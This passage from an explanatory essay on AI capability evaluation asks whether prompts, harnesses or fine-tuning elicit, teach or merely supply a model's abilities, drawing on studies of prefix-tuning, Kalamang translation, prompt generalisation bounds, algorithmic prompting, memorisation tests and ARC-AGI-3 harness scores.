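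*Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) uses swapped labels to test for latent knowledge. The researchers disturbed a model's activations, either by switching some off or by adding noise, and asked the model which they had done. They gave it an example with either the correct names or the names swapped. A model with no prior idea of the answer should find both versions equally easy to learn, as it would with arbitrary labels X and Y. Qwen models did better with the correct names. Gemma4-31B showed a much weaker difference, which may mean that it has a preference for the right answers too weak to appear without examples.

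### What a prompt cannot make a fixed model do

If prompts only select among tasks a model already knows, there should be some tasks that it can learn through training but not through prompting. Petrov, Torr and Bibi, in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, looked for such tasks using prefix-tuning, which trains the vectors of a prefix and leaves the model's weights unchanged. A prefix can do everything an ordinary prompt placed before the input can do, and more, so its limits also apply to prompts.

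Their argument concerns a single attention layer. Suppose that one word gives 60%, 30% and 10% of its attention to three others. A prefix can attract some of that attention to itself. If it takes half, the other three words keep 30%, 15% and 5%, in the same ratio as before. If *a* is the share that the prefix takes, the layer's output becomes

new output = *a* × *v* + (1 − *a*) × old output

where *v* is a vector that depends only on the prefix, if the prefix has a single position. The prefix can push the output towards *v*, but it can't make the layer attend to the second word more than the first. Fine-tuning can, because it changes the weights that determine attention.

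Petrov and colleagues showed the difference on very small transformers. They trained one to sort ten digits in ascending order, which it did with 91% accuracy. Fine-tuning all the weights taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, while the best prefix scored 0%.

They trained another model on four tasks: sorting digits in ascending order, sorting them in descending order, adding one to each digit, and adding two to each digit. When nothing indicated which task they wanted, the model performed each about a quarter of the time. A prefix for any one of the tasks raised accuracy on it to between 90% and 98%. In a deeper network trained on the same four tasks, a prefix produced a new combination, sorting in ascending order and then adding one, with 93% accuracy. But a prefix for that network reached only 1% accuracy on replacing each digit with the number of times it occurs, which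 needs a skill that the four tasks had not taught. A small adapter taught a similar model this task with 92% accuracy, while a prefix with the same number of trained parameters scored 0%.

The case is weaker for large models. Petrov and colleagues themselves show that a prefix in one layer can alter attention in the next by changing its inputs, and *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes the same. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) measured significant changes to attention in large language models that grew with the length of the prefix. The first version of Petrov and colleagues' paper called prefix-tuning "strictly less expressive" than fine-tuning, but the published version says "potentially less expressive". None of this contradicts the earlier proofs about what prompts can make a transformer compute, most of which rely on weights chosen for the purpose.

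*Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves that prompt tuning cannot make some single-layer transformers memorise certain pairs of examples, because the two examples share a word and the outputs for that word constrain each other.

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, found a limit on prompt tuning that follows from the Bayesian account. They trained small networks on sequences of coin tosses, with a new coin for each sequence and every bias equally likely. With a tuned prefix of six vectors, the networks predicted tosses of a coin that lands heads 20% of the time as well as any predictor could. No prefix, even one of 25 vectors, achieved this for a coin that was equally likely to land heads 20% or 80% of the time, but fine-tuning all the weights did.

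Tosses in a prompt can only narrow a uniform distribution over coin biases to a single peak. No sequence of tosses can produce a distribution in which the only possible biases are 20% and 80%. Pretraining included coins with both biases, so a prompt can be unable to make a model perform a task even when each component of the task is familiar from pretraining. This also limits a test that Petrov and colleagues suggest, in which a failed prefix is evidence that the model lacks some skill the task requires.

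### Translating from a grammar book

Petrov and colleagues predicted that in-context learning would not enable real models to translate into a language they had never seen, even with many translated sentences in the prompt. The Kalamang experiments test this prediction.

The original study, *Machine Translation from One Book* by Tanzer and colleagues, gave models a 500-page grammar of Kalamang, a word list and some translated sentences. The results suggested that models could learn to translate from such a grammar. But the book contains more than 1,000 translated examples as well as explanations, and the results did not show which had helped. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024) separated the two by giving Gemini 1.5 Flash different parts of the material. It scored the model's translations of 100 test sentences with chrF++, which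 measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

| In the prompt | Into Kalamang | Into English | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No material | 11.0 | 12.7 | 0 |
| The book's explanations | 22.6 | 27.5 | 81,300 |
| A word list | 29.1 | 27.9 | 9,000 |
| The book's translated examples | 30.8 | 34.7 | 18,300 |
| The examples, reformatted with word-by-word glosses | 33.7 | 32.8 | 22,700 |
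| The whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 | 99,600 |
| Examples chosen for each word of the test sentence | 38.9 | 33.4 | 800 |

The score for translation into Kalamang more than tripled, so the prediction of complete failure was wrong. But the explanations seem to have contributed little. Adding them to the glossed examples raised the score by only 0.7 points, and alone they did worse than a word list a ninth as long. Aycock and colleagues could predict a prompt's score from the share of the test sentences' vocabulary it contained, which accounts for the whole book's small advantage. In Guarani, which Gemini already partly knew, the whole book lowered the score from 26.6 to 22.2.

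Fine-tuning a small model on the book's translated sentences was about as useful in this case as putting them in a large model's prompt. Aycock and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter translation model on the sentences, and it scored 34.2 into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini with the whole book. It did worse into English, at 28.6.

Gemini could use some grammatical information when the task required it. Aycock and colleagues replaced the explanations with a list of Kalamang's general features, such as its word order, and asked the model to distinguish a genuine sentence from a version with its words rearranged. The model scored up to three points higher with this list and the translated examples than with the examples alone.

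Later studies removed the translated examples. *Explicit Learning and the LLM in Machine Translation* (2025) made "new" languages by enciphering French and Latin, so the model could not have seen them before. *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (2026) invented pairs of languages defined by formal rules and gave the model only those rules. Some models translated well when the grammar had a few hundred words, which is the best evidence that a model can use a description of a language. Accuracy fell sharply as grammars approached the several thousand words that a human language needs, and on sentences longer than 20 words. Aycock and colleagues' result may therefore reflect the length and style of a 500-page reference work more than an inability of models to follow grammatical rules.

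Training can also improve the skill of using such a prompt. *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (2026) gave models dictionary entries, translated sentences and an extract from a grammar. Some of the test languages, such as Dinka and Wolof, had no relatives in the training data. The paper describes the effect as elicitation. If so, the capability elicited is learning to translate from a prompt, and the prompt still has to supply the Dinka words.

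### Is all learning selection?

A deeper objection to the distinction between recognition and learning is that a Bayesian learner can never come to believe a rule to which it initially gave zero probability. Any rule it learns must have had some probability from the start, so learning the rule also means shifting probability among existing possibilities. Pan and colleagues concede a version of this point, saying that a model that learns to use abstract labels may be matching the pattern to concepts from pretraining, which could count as "an advanced form" of task recognition.

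Solomonoff's universal predictor, which Genewein and colleagues discuss, is an extreme case. It is a theoretical ideal that assigns some initial probability to every pattern a computer could generate. For each pattern, some prompt will bring its predictions close to that pattern. If a task counts as known whenever it has some initial probability, then all of these patterns count as known, and the predictor only recognises tasks from prompts and never learns new ones.

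On this view, recognition and learning differ only in how many bits the selection takes. In the 16-input example, if the model gives 99% of its initial weight to its eight known rules and spreads the other 1% evenly over all 65,536 labellings, selecting a known rule takes about 3 bits. Selecting a particular labelling outside the eight takes log2(6,553,600), or about 22.6 bits. Both selections follow the same formula, and a model could also have rules that take an intermediate number of bits to select.

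I think the best reply is to accept the common scale and measure how much the model contributes. A model with no knowledge of the task would need 16 bits for the 16 labels. This model needs 3 bits for a known rule, so it contributes 13. For an arbitrary labelling it needs 22.6 bits, 6.6 more than a model with no knowledge, because it must first discard the rules it treats as more likely. The objection is right that no sharp boundary separates the two processes, but the model's contribution can still be large, zero or negative. For a real task, though, we would have to determine how many bits a model with no knowledge would need, which is as hard as finding the shortest program that does the task without the model.

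Another reply is that giving a task some initial weight is a very weak form of knowing it. Genewein and colleagues note that the universal predictor may need extremely long prompts, and whether short ones could be enough is an open problem. Crediting the predictor with every task repeats the mistake of crediting a blank computer with every program. The networks people train are also not universal in this sense, as the failures with sorting and coins show.

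Researchers can also investigate where the initial weight came from by comparing how easily a model learns a true rule and a scrambled version of it. The study of disturbed activations used swapped names for this comparison, and Marosi and Antal used chess moves. The comparison requires a fair scrambled version, but no estimate of total complexity.

A last reply is that the two abilities compete, which would be surprising if they were one process. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found this competition during pretraining, and found that models with more of it are worse at in-context learning. But studies of this kind separate the abilities by manipulating labels, so they may only distinguish using the input-label pairings from ignoring them.

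The difference between learning a task and recognising a known one is gradual in practice. *ConlangBench* (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B on about a million tokens of translated text in each of eight invented languages. The model's chrF++ score for translation into Interlingua, which resembles Italian and Spanish, rose from 58.3 to 70.8, and its score for Klingon rose from 7.9 to 56.5. It learned far more Klingon than Interlingua from this training, but it would be arbitrary to say that it learned one language and recognised the other.

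Kalamang may divide similarly, into grammar that a model can mostly recognise and vocabulary that it must learn. Linguists have described the language by nearly 100 general features, which would carry at most about 100 bits if each were a yes-or-no choice. A model that knows many languages could identify most of these features from a few sentences. The dictionary has over 3,000 entries, and even at 10 bits each, they would carry over 30,000 bits that the model could not get from knowing other languages. This would explain why vocabulary predicted the scores so well.

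### The six cases

We can apply the distinction to the six cases by putting the material in a prompt and asking what the model predicts beyond it.

| Case | What the prompt settles | What the model adds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked skill | Which of two ways to answer | Good answers to any question | Recognition |
| Phone book | 1,000 numbers | Nothing | Learning |
| Door code | One number | Nothing | Learning |
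| Answer key | The test answers | Nothing | Learning, never supplying |
| Grammar book | Vocabulary and some grammar | English, and patterns from other languages | Some of each |
| Blank computer | The whole method | Only the execution | Unclear |

The locked skill is an easy case here because the password, however long, only has to select one of two ways of answering that the model has already learned.

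We classify the door code correctly, as learned from the prompt, only if we ask what the model adds. If we defined recognition more loosely, as any choice among outputs the model could already produce, the code would count as recognised.

The distinction between learning from a prompt and recognising a known task has no category for a prompt that does the work itself, as an answer key does. The blank computer is a harder case, because a program lets it answer correctly on endless new inputs, which looks like recognition. Whether to attribute the correct answers to the machine or the prompt depends on how much of the method the prompt contains.

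## When a prompt supplies the answer

Whether a correct answer should be credited to the prompt or the model depends on what the prompt contains. A prompt can include the answers, a hint chosen for each question, or a procedure for working out any answer. Counting the bits in the prompt exposes most cases where the answers are included, and hiding the answers from whoever chooses the prompts prevents hints, but procedures are much harder to deal with.

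### Counting the answers a prompt can hold

Suppose a model scores 90% on 10,000 four-option questions when given a particular 50-token prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most log2(100,000), or 16.6 bits, so the whole prompt carries at most about 830 bits. A four-option answer takes 2 bits, so the prompt can contain at most 415 of the 10,000 answers.

However, 830 bits can raise a score by more than this count suggests. A model that copied 415 answers and guessed the rest would score about 28%. But there are 10²⁵⁰ possible 50-token prompts. If each one made the model guess in a different random pattern, most would score close to 25%, and someone who knew the answers and could try every prompt would find one that scored about 40%.

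A standard statistical argument limits how much this kind of selection can inflate a score. Take a single prompt chosen before the test, and let *a* be the model's accuracy with it over all questions of the same kind. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that its score on *N* randomly drawn questions exceeds *a* by more than ε is at most exp(−2*N*ε²). If someone can pick from *M* prompts, the chance that at least one of them is this lucky is at most *M* times as large. Setting *M* exp(−2*N*ε²) equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives

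ε = √((ln *M* + ln(1/δ)) / 2*N*)

With probability at least 1 − δ, no prompt's score exceeds its true accuracy by more than ε. For *M* = 10²⁵⁰, *N* = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, ε is about 0.17. A model that scores 90% should therefore get at least 73% of new questions right, however thoroughly someone searched for the prompt.

The bound is much tighter when the prompt was chosen from fewer options. For a list of 100 prompts written before the test, ε is 0.02. With 50-token prompts and 100 questions, ε is 1.7, which rules out nothing because no score can exceed 1. Long prompts also loosen the bound, and at 1,000 tokens ε is 0.76 even with 10,000 questions.

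*Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) applied bounds of this kind to CLIP, a model that classifies images by comparing them with a written description of each category. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, CLIP's test error with descriptions written by people was 25.6%, and the simple bound guaranteed an error of at most 44.8%.

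They tightened the bound by replacing ln *M* with roughly ln(1/*P*), where *P* is the probability that a language model gives to the prompt. Ordinary English is a tiny fraction of all possible strings of tokens, so the model gives a natural prompt a probability far above 1/*M*. This lowered the ImageNet bound to 31.9%.

Akinwande and colleagues also tried to make prompts memorise. A search program built each description by repeatedly adding whichever of CLIP's 49,408 tokens most improved accuracy on the training images. As they randomly labelled more of the images in CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, accuracy on training and test images fell together. The prompts were too short to memorise the random labels, since ten descriptions of five tokens carry at most 780 bits, while random labels for all 50,000 training images would take about 166,000.

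With little data, the bound on a prompt's error depends heavily on the probability the language model assigns to the prompt. In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) therefore first gave the language model a description of what the prompt was for. "Is this hate speech?" is a fairly probable prompt once the model has been given the subject of hate-speech detection. With 160 examples, they showed at 90% confidence that this prompt's error was at most 46.8%. The error on test data was 11.2%, so the bound is loose, but earlier methods usually can't rule out any error rate with fewer than 1,000 examples.

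These bounds concern whether a score will carry over to new questions, which a fresh test would measure more directly. They do not show where the ability came from. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis assumes the pretrained model can already do well with some prompt. It also assumes that the model did not train on the images used to choose the prompt, which outsiders cannot check for CLIP because its training data are not public.

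### Hints chosen for each question

The calculation above assumes one prompt for the whole test. Suppose instead that an evaluator looks up the correct answer to each question and then picks one of four prompts: "Think carefully", "Take your time", "Work step by step" or "Check your reasoning". None of these prompts contains an answer, but a choice among four carries 2 bits, enough to specify the answer to a four-option question. If the model has learned that the first phrase means A, the second B, and so on, it can score 100% without reading the questions.

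Across 10,000 questions, the evaluator's choices carry 20,000 bits, even though each prompt is only a few words long. There are 4^*N* ways to assign the prompts to *N* questions, so ln *M* becomes *N* ln 4. The *N* cancels, so ε is at least √(ln 4 / 2), or about 0.83, however many questions the test has.

This can happen without any code or intention to cheat. If a model guesses afresh with each of the four prompts and the evaluator keeps the best result for each question, lucky guesses will raise its score from 25% to 68%, as they do with pass@*k*. An evaluator who asks "Are you sure?" only after wrong answers also reveals which answers are wrong. A model that guesses, then picks a different option whenever it is asked this, will raise its score from 25% to 50%.

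In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was responding to small movements questioners unknowingly made when the horse reached the right number. Hans usually failed when the questioner did not know the answer. If there were 16 possible answers, the timing of one such movement could convey 4 bits.

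The same precaution works for models. A person or program that chooses prompts may read the question but must not see the answer or learn whether the model answered correctly. Software that searches a textbook for passages related to each question meets this condition, though the passages may still contain the answer.

A questioner can also provide a method. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates asks a slave boy who has never studied geometry how to double the area of a square with sides of two feet. The boy suggests sides of four feet and then three, which give areas of 16 and 9 square feet instead of 8. Socrates then draws the square's diagonal and asks him simple questions until he agrees that a square built on that diagonal has twice the original area.

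Socrates takes this as evidence that the boy was recollecting something he already knew. The boy followed each step and recognised his own mistakes, but Socrates supplied the diagonal, the idea the boy had been missing. The method works for every square, so testing the boy on squares of other sizes would not reveal where he got it.

### Why new questions do not expose a procedure

An algorithm written in a prompt works as well on new questions as on old ones, while an answer key works only for the questions it covers. In *Teaching Algorithmic Reasoning via In-context Learning*, Zhou, Nova and colleagues (2022) taught arithmetic to Codex, an OpenAI model of the time, by writing algorithms in the prompt rather than changing the model's weights.

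Ordinary worked examples can be ambiguous. In 182 + 376, adding 2 and 6 gives a carry of 0, and adding 8 and 7 gives a carry of 1. This fits the usual rule for carrying, but it also fits a rule that two even digits never produce a carry. Zhou and colleagues therefore wrote out every step, including the reason for each carry. They also copied the remaining digits into each step so that the model always worked on the last digit and never had to find its place in a long number.

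For addition, the prompt contained three such examples, with answers of up to five digits. Codex could then add numbers with answers of up to 19 digits. The table gives its accuracy on the longest problems tested.

| Task | Length | Algorithm in the prompt | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 19 digits | 90.5% | 9.5% |
| Subtraction | 14 digits | 65.6% | 16.7% |
| Multiplication | 7 digits | 79.7% | 5.5% |
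| Whether a list has an odd number of ones | 20 items | 95.0% | 50.0% |

Success on problems much longer than the examples is usually good evidence that a model has learned a general rule, but in this case the prompt spelled out the rule.

Zhou and colleagues put errors into the worked steps to check whether Codex was following the prompt or relying on an existing ability to add. Accuracy fell slightly when a minority of the steps contained errors and to nearly 0% when all of them did, so Codex was evidently carrying out the written procedure. In the classification tasks in the previous section, by contrast, wrong labels often did little harm.

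The drop in Codex's score shows only that it did not use any ability it had to add when instructed to do something else. It may have been able to add but followed the bad instructions anyway. If its score had stayed the same despite the errors, that would have been good evidence of an existing skill.

The multiplication prompt left more of the calculation to the model. Multiplying every pair of digits separately would have taken too many steps, so the prompt split long numbers into groups of up to three digits and had Codex multiply each group by a single digit in one step. Codex could already do this fairly well, but was much less accurate with longer numbers. It therefore relied on its weights to compute the smaller products and followed the prompt's plan for combining them.

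Current models also do better when the prompt supplies a method. ASI-Bench, a set of 60 research tasks, has prompts that give different amounts of guidance. According to a press release from Unizen AI, a Swedish company that tested its own software on the benchmark, 18 combinations of models and software averaged 26.6 out of 100 when the prompt gave only the objective and the data, 24.3 points lower than when it gave the full method. If these figures are right, nearly half of the average score with full guidance depended on the method in the prompt.

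The result of a held-out test also depends on which questions count as the same kind. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, gives the example of deciding whether 432,150 is composite, meaning a product of smaller whole numbers. People find this hard for large numbers in general but easy for those that end in 0. A prompt saying that numbers ending in 0 are composite would work on new questions about such numbers, and a test containing only those questions would make the model look much better at recognising composites than it was.

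### Giving the prompt to another solver

One way to test whether a prompt contains a procedure is to imagine giving it to a patient clerk who reads English and follows written instructions exactly, but knows nothing about the subject. The clerk could add 19-digit numbers by following Zhou and colleagues' prompt, so that prompt must contain the method. If the prompt only said to imitate a professional translator, the clerk could not translate a sentence of French, so that prompt does not contain a method for translating.

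Real substitutes are as hard to choose as control models, since they must be able to use the prompt without already knowing the task. Some prompts are also strings of odd tokens that a search program found for one particular model, and a clerk couldn't use them even if they contained information about the task.

The software company Agno reports a substitution of this kind on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games discussed below. Gemini Flash, a relatively small and cheap model, scored 37.3 on its own. With notes written by GPT-5.6, it scored 96.4 and used a third as many output tokens. The notes clearly contributed a lot, but the substitute already had some skill at the games, so a clerk with the same notes might do much worse. The content of the notes also matters, because a player who has finished a game can write down the solution as well as the rules.

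An evaluator could give the same prompt to a series of increasingly capable substitutes for the model. The weakest one that succeeds would give an upper limit on what the original model had to contribute. For some tasks, that substitute might be an ordinary computer. Unizen AI says its software scored 79.9 on ASI-Bench using programs built for each task, with no language model running. The result is unofficial and self-reported, but it illustrates how little credit a language model would deserve for running programs that someone else had written for the test.

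### Comparing lengths

Another test compares the length of the prompt with the length of the shortest program that does the task without a model, which the measure of task complexity also uses. A prompt much shorter than that program cannot contain the whole procedure, but a longer one might.

The test is inconclusive when the prompt is longer than a program that performs the task. A program that adds two numbers fits on one line, so almost any prompt with a few paragraphs is longer, even one that contains no arithmetic.

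A very short prompt can also supply the hardest part of a task. The boy in the *Meno* was stuck without the idea in the three-word hint "Draw the diagonal." If he could otherwise have found it by trying 1,000 constructions, the hint saved him about 10 bits of search. Although length is a good measure of how much a prompt contains, it doesn't reliably show how hard the task would have been for the solver without the prompt.

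Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, used a comparison of lengths to decide whether a model has memorised a particular text. It is not enough that some prompt makes the model produce the text, because a model that follows instructions will repeat whatever a user asks it to repeat. They therefore look for a prompt shorter than the text and calculate an adversarial compression ratio:

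ratio = tokens in the text / tokens in the shortest prompt that makes the model output it exactly

In their experiments, a text from the training data counts as memorised if this ratio is greater than 1. The survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) notes that this measure resembles Kolmogorov complexity, with a prompt in place of a program.

To find short prompts, the search starts with five random tokens and changes them until the model produces the text. If it succeeds, it tries again with one token fewer. If it fails after a set number of steps, it adds five tokens. As with task complexity, this gives only an upper limit on the length of the shortest prompt.

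By this test, Pythia-1.4B, an open model, had memorised nearly half of a set of famous quotations, as well as some sentences from Wikipedia. The search found no shorter prompt for any of 100 random strings, or for sentences from news articles published after the model's training.

The test also found text that models appeared to have forgotten. After 16 steps of unlearning, a model could no longer complete any of the targeted answers exactly, but for a considerable share of them, a prompt shorter than the answer could still elicit it.

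The result for random strings follows from counting. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 50,000 times as many ten-token strings as shorter prompts. So whatever the model has learned, at most about one in 50,000 of these strings can have a shorter prompt that produces it.

The result for news articles is less secure. The search can use any token in the vocabulary, so each prompt token carries up to 15.6 bits, while a good model might need only 4 bits per token to encode ordinary prose. Ten prompt tokens, carrying up to 156 bits, could therefore specify a 30-token sentence the model had never seen, which would take about 120 bits. The ratio would be 3 without any memorisation. This did not happen in the experiments, but it might with a better model or a better search. Counting bits instead of tokens would avoid the problem. Schwarzschild and colleagues chose tokens because they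 are easier to explain to people without technical training, including in court.

They also set aside prompts like "count from 1 to 1000", which produce a long output from a short instruction. It's unclear whether these should count as memorisation under copyright. The high ratio is still correct as a measure of who did the work, because the instruction is too short to contain all the numbers. The model must have contributed most of the output, whether it remembered the sequence or worked it out.

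### Playing chess with a waterfall

Like task complexity, the comparison of lengths ignores running time. Aaronson's discussion of a waterfall suggests a comparison that takes it into account.

Philosophers including Hilary Putnam and John Searle have made versions of the argument that almost any physical system can be described as carrying out any computation. In a waterfall, each arrangement of the water at the top leads to a particular arrangement at the bottom. Someone could let each starting arrangement represent a chess position and label the arrangement it leads to with a good move in that position. Under this description, the waterfall plays chess. On this argument, what a computation means depends on an observer.

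Aaronson notes that someone using the waterfall to choose a chess move would have to convert the position into an arrangement of water, then convert the result back into a move. Any procedure for doing this would almost certainly have to solve the chess problem itself. He conjectures that for any chess program that consults a waterfall, there is an equally good one that doesn't and that needs similar time and memory, which would mean the waterfall contributes nothing to the chess.

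Computer scientists face a similar problem when they try to identify the hardest problems in P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. They count a problem among the hardest if a translator can use its solutions to solve every other problem in P, but they restrict the translator, for example by allowing its working memory to grow only with the logarithm of the input's length. If the translator's only limit were the time limit that defines P, every problem would qualify, because the translator could solve the other problems without using the solutions. Aaronson concludes that calling two computations equivalent is informative only if the translator is too weak to solve either problem on its own.

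The same reasoning applies to a prompted model. The model corresponds to the waterfall, while the prompt and any software that prepares the questions or interprets the answers correspond to the translator. The model deserves little credit if the rest could do the task in similar time and memory with something simple replacing the model. An answer key needs only a text search, and the program for the blank computer needs only another computer. A password, however, cannot write code without the model. Under this comparison, a trained Go network also gets credit for the computing it saves, which it would not get under a measure of program length.

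It is hard to say what counts as "something simple". A computer could replace Codex in the addition experiment if someone rewrote the prompt as a program, but the programmer might fill in details that the prompt had left to the model. Aaronson's waterfall claim is also a conjecture, and comparable claims about language models would be at least as hard to prove.

The form of a question can also supply part of the answer. Aaronson points out that factoring a number is trivial if the number is given as a list of its prime factors. Software that prepares questions for a model can likewise do part of the task, for example by turning a picture of a maze into a list of open paths.

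### Two harnesses for ARC-AGI-3

A harness is the software that runs a model and controls its input, the information it retains between requests and the tools it can use. Like a prompt, a harness can contain answers or procedures, but it can also just give the model better access to its own work.

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. Players receive no instructions and must discover the rules and goal by acting. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

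ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the difference. The Standard harness gives models from every company the same minimal interface, and each model decides which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning between requests, and it shortens long conversations through a process called compaction so that the model can build on its earlier work. ARC Prize tested both at several levels of reasoning effort:

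| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The adapter made more difference than the reasoning setting. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, from the technology news site TNW, reports that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. The article argues that 99.9% is the score of an assembled system, while OpenAI sells a model.

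However, the adapter's features are general and do not contain the rules of the games. These scores are for the semi-private games, which outside developers cannot study in advance. The adapter preserves Astra's own reasoning about the game it is playing. A clerk given the adapter could keep better notes but would still have to work out every game.

OpenAI had tested similar features on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Sol could see its recent moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

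This works as a rough substitution test, since Sol with these features did much worse than Astra. The comparison is imperfect because the games differed and OpenAI used its own harness for Sol, but it suggests that memory features alone don't solve the games and that Astra itself supplied most of what it needed.

A harness can also contain much outside knowledge. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a "Human Intelligence Harness" from April 2026, into which the organisation built as much human intelligence as possible. It scored 95.3% on the public games. A general-purpose harness with memory and tools for running code scored 5.2% the following month. The 95.3% score is close to Astra's, but people had supplied much of the skill behind it.

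Other developers have reported similar gains with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Strands Agents says that its open-source harness raised the model's score from 30.16% to 99.95%. TNW reports that the same model went from scoring 30.2% to completing every level with a harness from Nvidia.

These results are harder to interpret than ARC Prize's own. Harness developers can study the public games, and a harness is easily long enough to contain the solutions to all 25. Counting bits therefore cannot rule out that it does. Evaluators would have to inspect the code or run it on games its developers had never seen.

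It also matters who wrote a procedure. In another test, ARC Prize let Astra run its own code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote programs to find routes, handle combat, predict patrol movements and check those predictions against the game. Someone else might win easily with these programs, but that wouldn't count against Astra, because it wrote them during the test. A substitution test should therefore include only material that came from outside the model.

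ARC Prize plans to report scores from both harnesses because they measure different things. The adapter elicited the capability if that means learning to play an unfamiliar game, but supplied part of it if the capability includes deciding what to write down and relying only on those notes. Someone assessing misuse should pay more attention to the higher score because, according to TNW, any developer can use the features behind it.

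### The six cases

We can test each intervention by giving it to the clerk.

| Case | What the clerk receives | Does the clerk succeed? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked skill | The password | No | Elicitation |
| Phone book | The 1,000 entries | Yes | Not elicitation |
| Door code | The code | Yes | Not elicitation |
| Answer key | The key | Yes | Supplying |
| Grammar book | The book | Slowly, and in part | Some of each |
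| Blank computer | The program | Yes, given enough time | Supplying |

The test still works for the locked skill if an auditor uses a few demonstrations instead of the password, because a clerk who can't program would not learn to do so from a handful of solutions. It works less well with long training, because a clerk who studied thousands of solutions might learn to program and would then no longer be a suitable substitute.

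The test cannot distinguish teaching from supplying the answer in the phone book and door code cases, and neither can the criteria based on program length and control models.

For the grammar book, a simple program might be a more useful comparison than a clerk. The program could replace each English word with its entry in the Kalamang dictionary and apply a few word-order rules. The improvement of Gemini's translations over the program's would roughly measure what the model added to what the book supplied.

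## What changes inside the model

The clerk test classifies a prompt by its content. Researchers who have a model's weights can also examine how the model arrives at its answer. The mechanistic criterion classifies an intervention as eliciting a capability if it only activated an existing internal computation that solves the task, and as teaching the capability if that computation is new.

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can read activations with a probe, delete parts of the network (pruning or ablation), or copy activations from one run of a model into another (patching). A circuit is the set of parts that together perform a task.

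### Wrappers

In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) divide each input into an instruction, which they call the identifier, and the data it applies to. In "count the a's in banana", the identifier is "count the a's in" and the data is "banana". A model has the capability an identifier calls for if a weighted sum of the activations in some layer gives the correct answer for every input with that identifier. A model can therefore have a capability that its output does not show. Requiring a correct answer for every input is a deliberate idealisation, since real models make mistakes.

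Jain and colleagues call an existing capability *f* relevant to a fine-tuning task if fine-tuning on a comparatively small dataset can turn it into *g*(*f*(*x*)), where *g* is an added step that makes the output correct on the fine-tuning examples. The capability is strongly relevant if the output is also correct on the rest of the task, and weakly relevant otherwise. When *f* is only weakly relevant, *g* is often located in a few identifiable parts of the network, and they call it a wrapper.

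In their main experiment, they pretrained small transformers to count letters in strings. In one version, 99.9% of the counting examples were for the letter *a* and 0.1% for *b*. They then fine-tuned this model to count *b* on strings that always had exactly one more *b* than *a*, so it could succeed by counting *a* and adding one. The model did well on new strings with the same pattern and badly on others, which suggests that it had learned this shortcut.

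Pruning supported this explanation. After fine-tuning with a low learning rate, removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored the model's ability to count *a* and damaged its performance on the new task. The search for these neurons used examples of counting *a*, so it supplied some information about that task. But choosing, for example, 15 neurons from 10,000 supplies at most about 200 bits, and deleting neurons is unlikely to build a counting procedure. In most settings, linear probes could still read the number of *a*'s from the fine-tuned model's layers. This evidence was weaker after fine-tuning with a higher learning rate, which can damage the old mechanism.

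Jain and colleagues also trained models to regain what fine-tuning had apparently removed. They fine-tuned small language models that write children's stories, using several methods to stop them writing plot twists. Two of the resulting models put twists in 12% of their stories, the same share as a control that had seen no twists in pretraining. After 30 steps of training on twists, the two models reached 56% and 44%, and the control reached 31%. After 300 steps, the two models reached 69% and 81%, and the control 44%. Relearning speed still measures only how much training a model needs, so the pruning and probing results add more to the criteria discussed earlier.

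### Skills that prompts cannot yet reach

Training can also build a capability before ordinary prompts can elicit it. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, trained an image generator on large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, and asked it for small blue circles, which were not in its training data. They saved copies of the model (checkpoints) throughout training and tested each in three ways.

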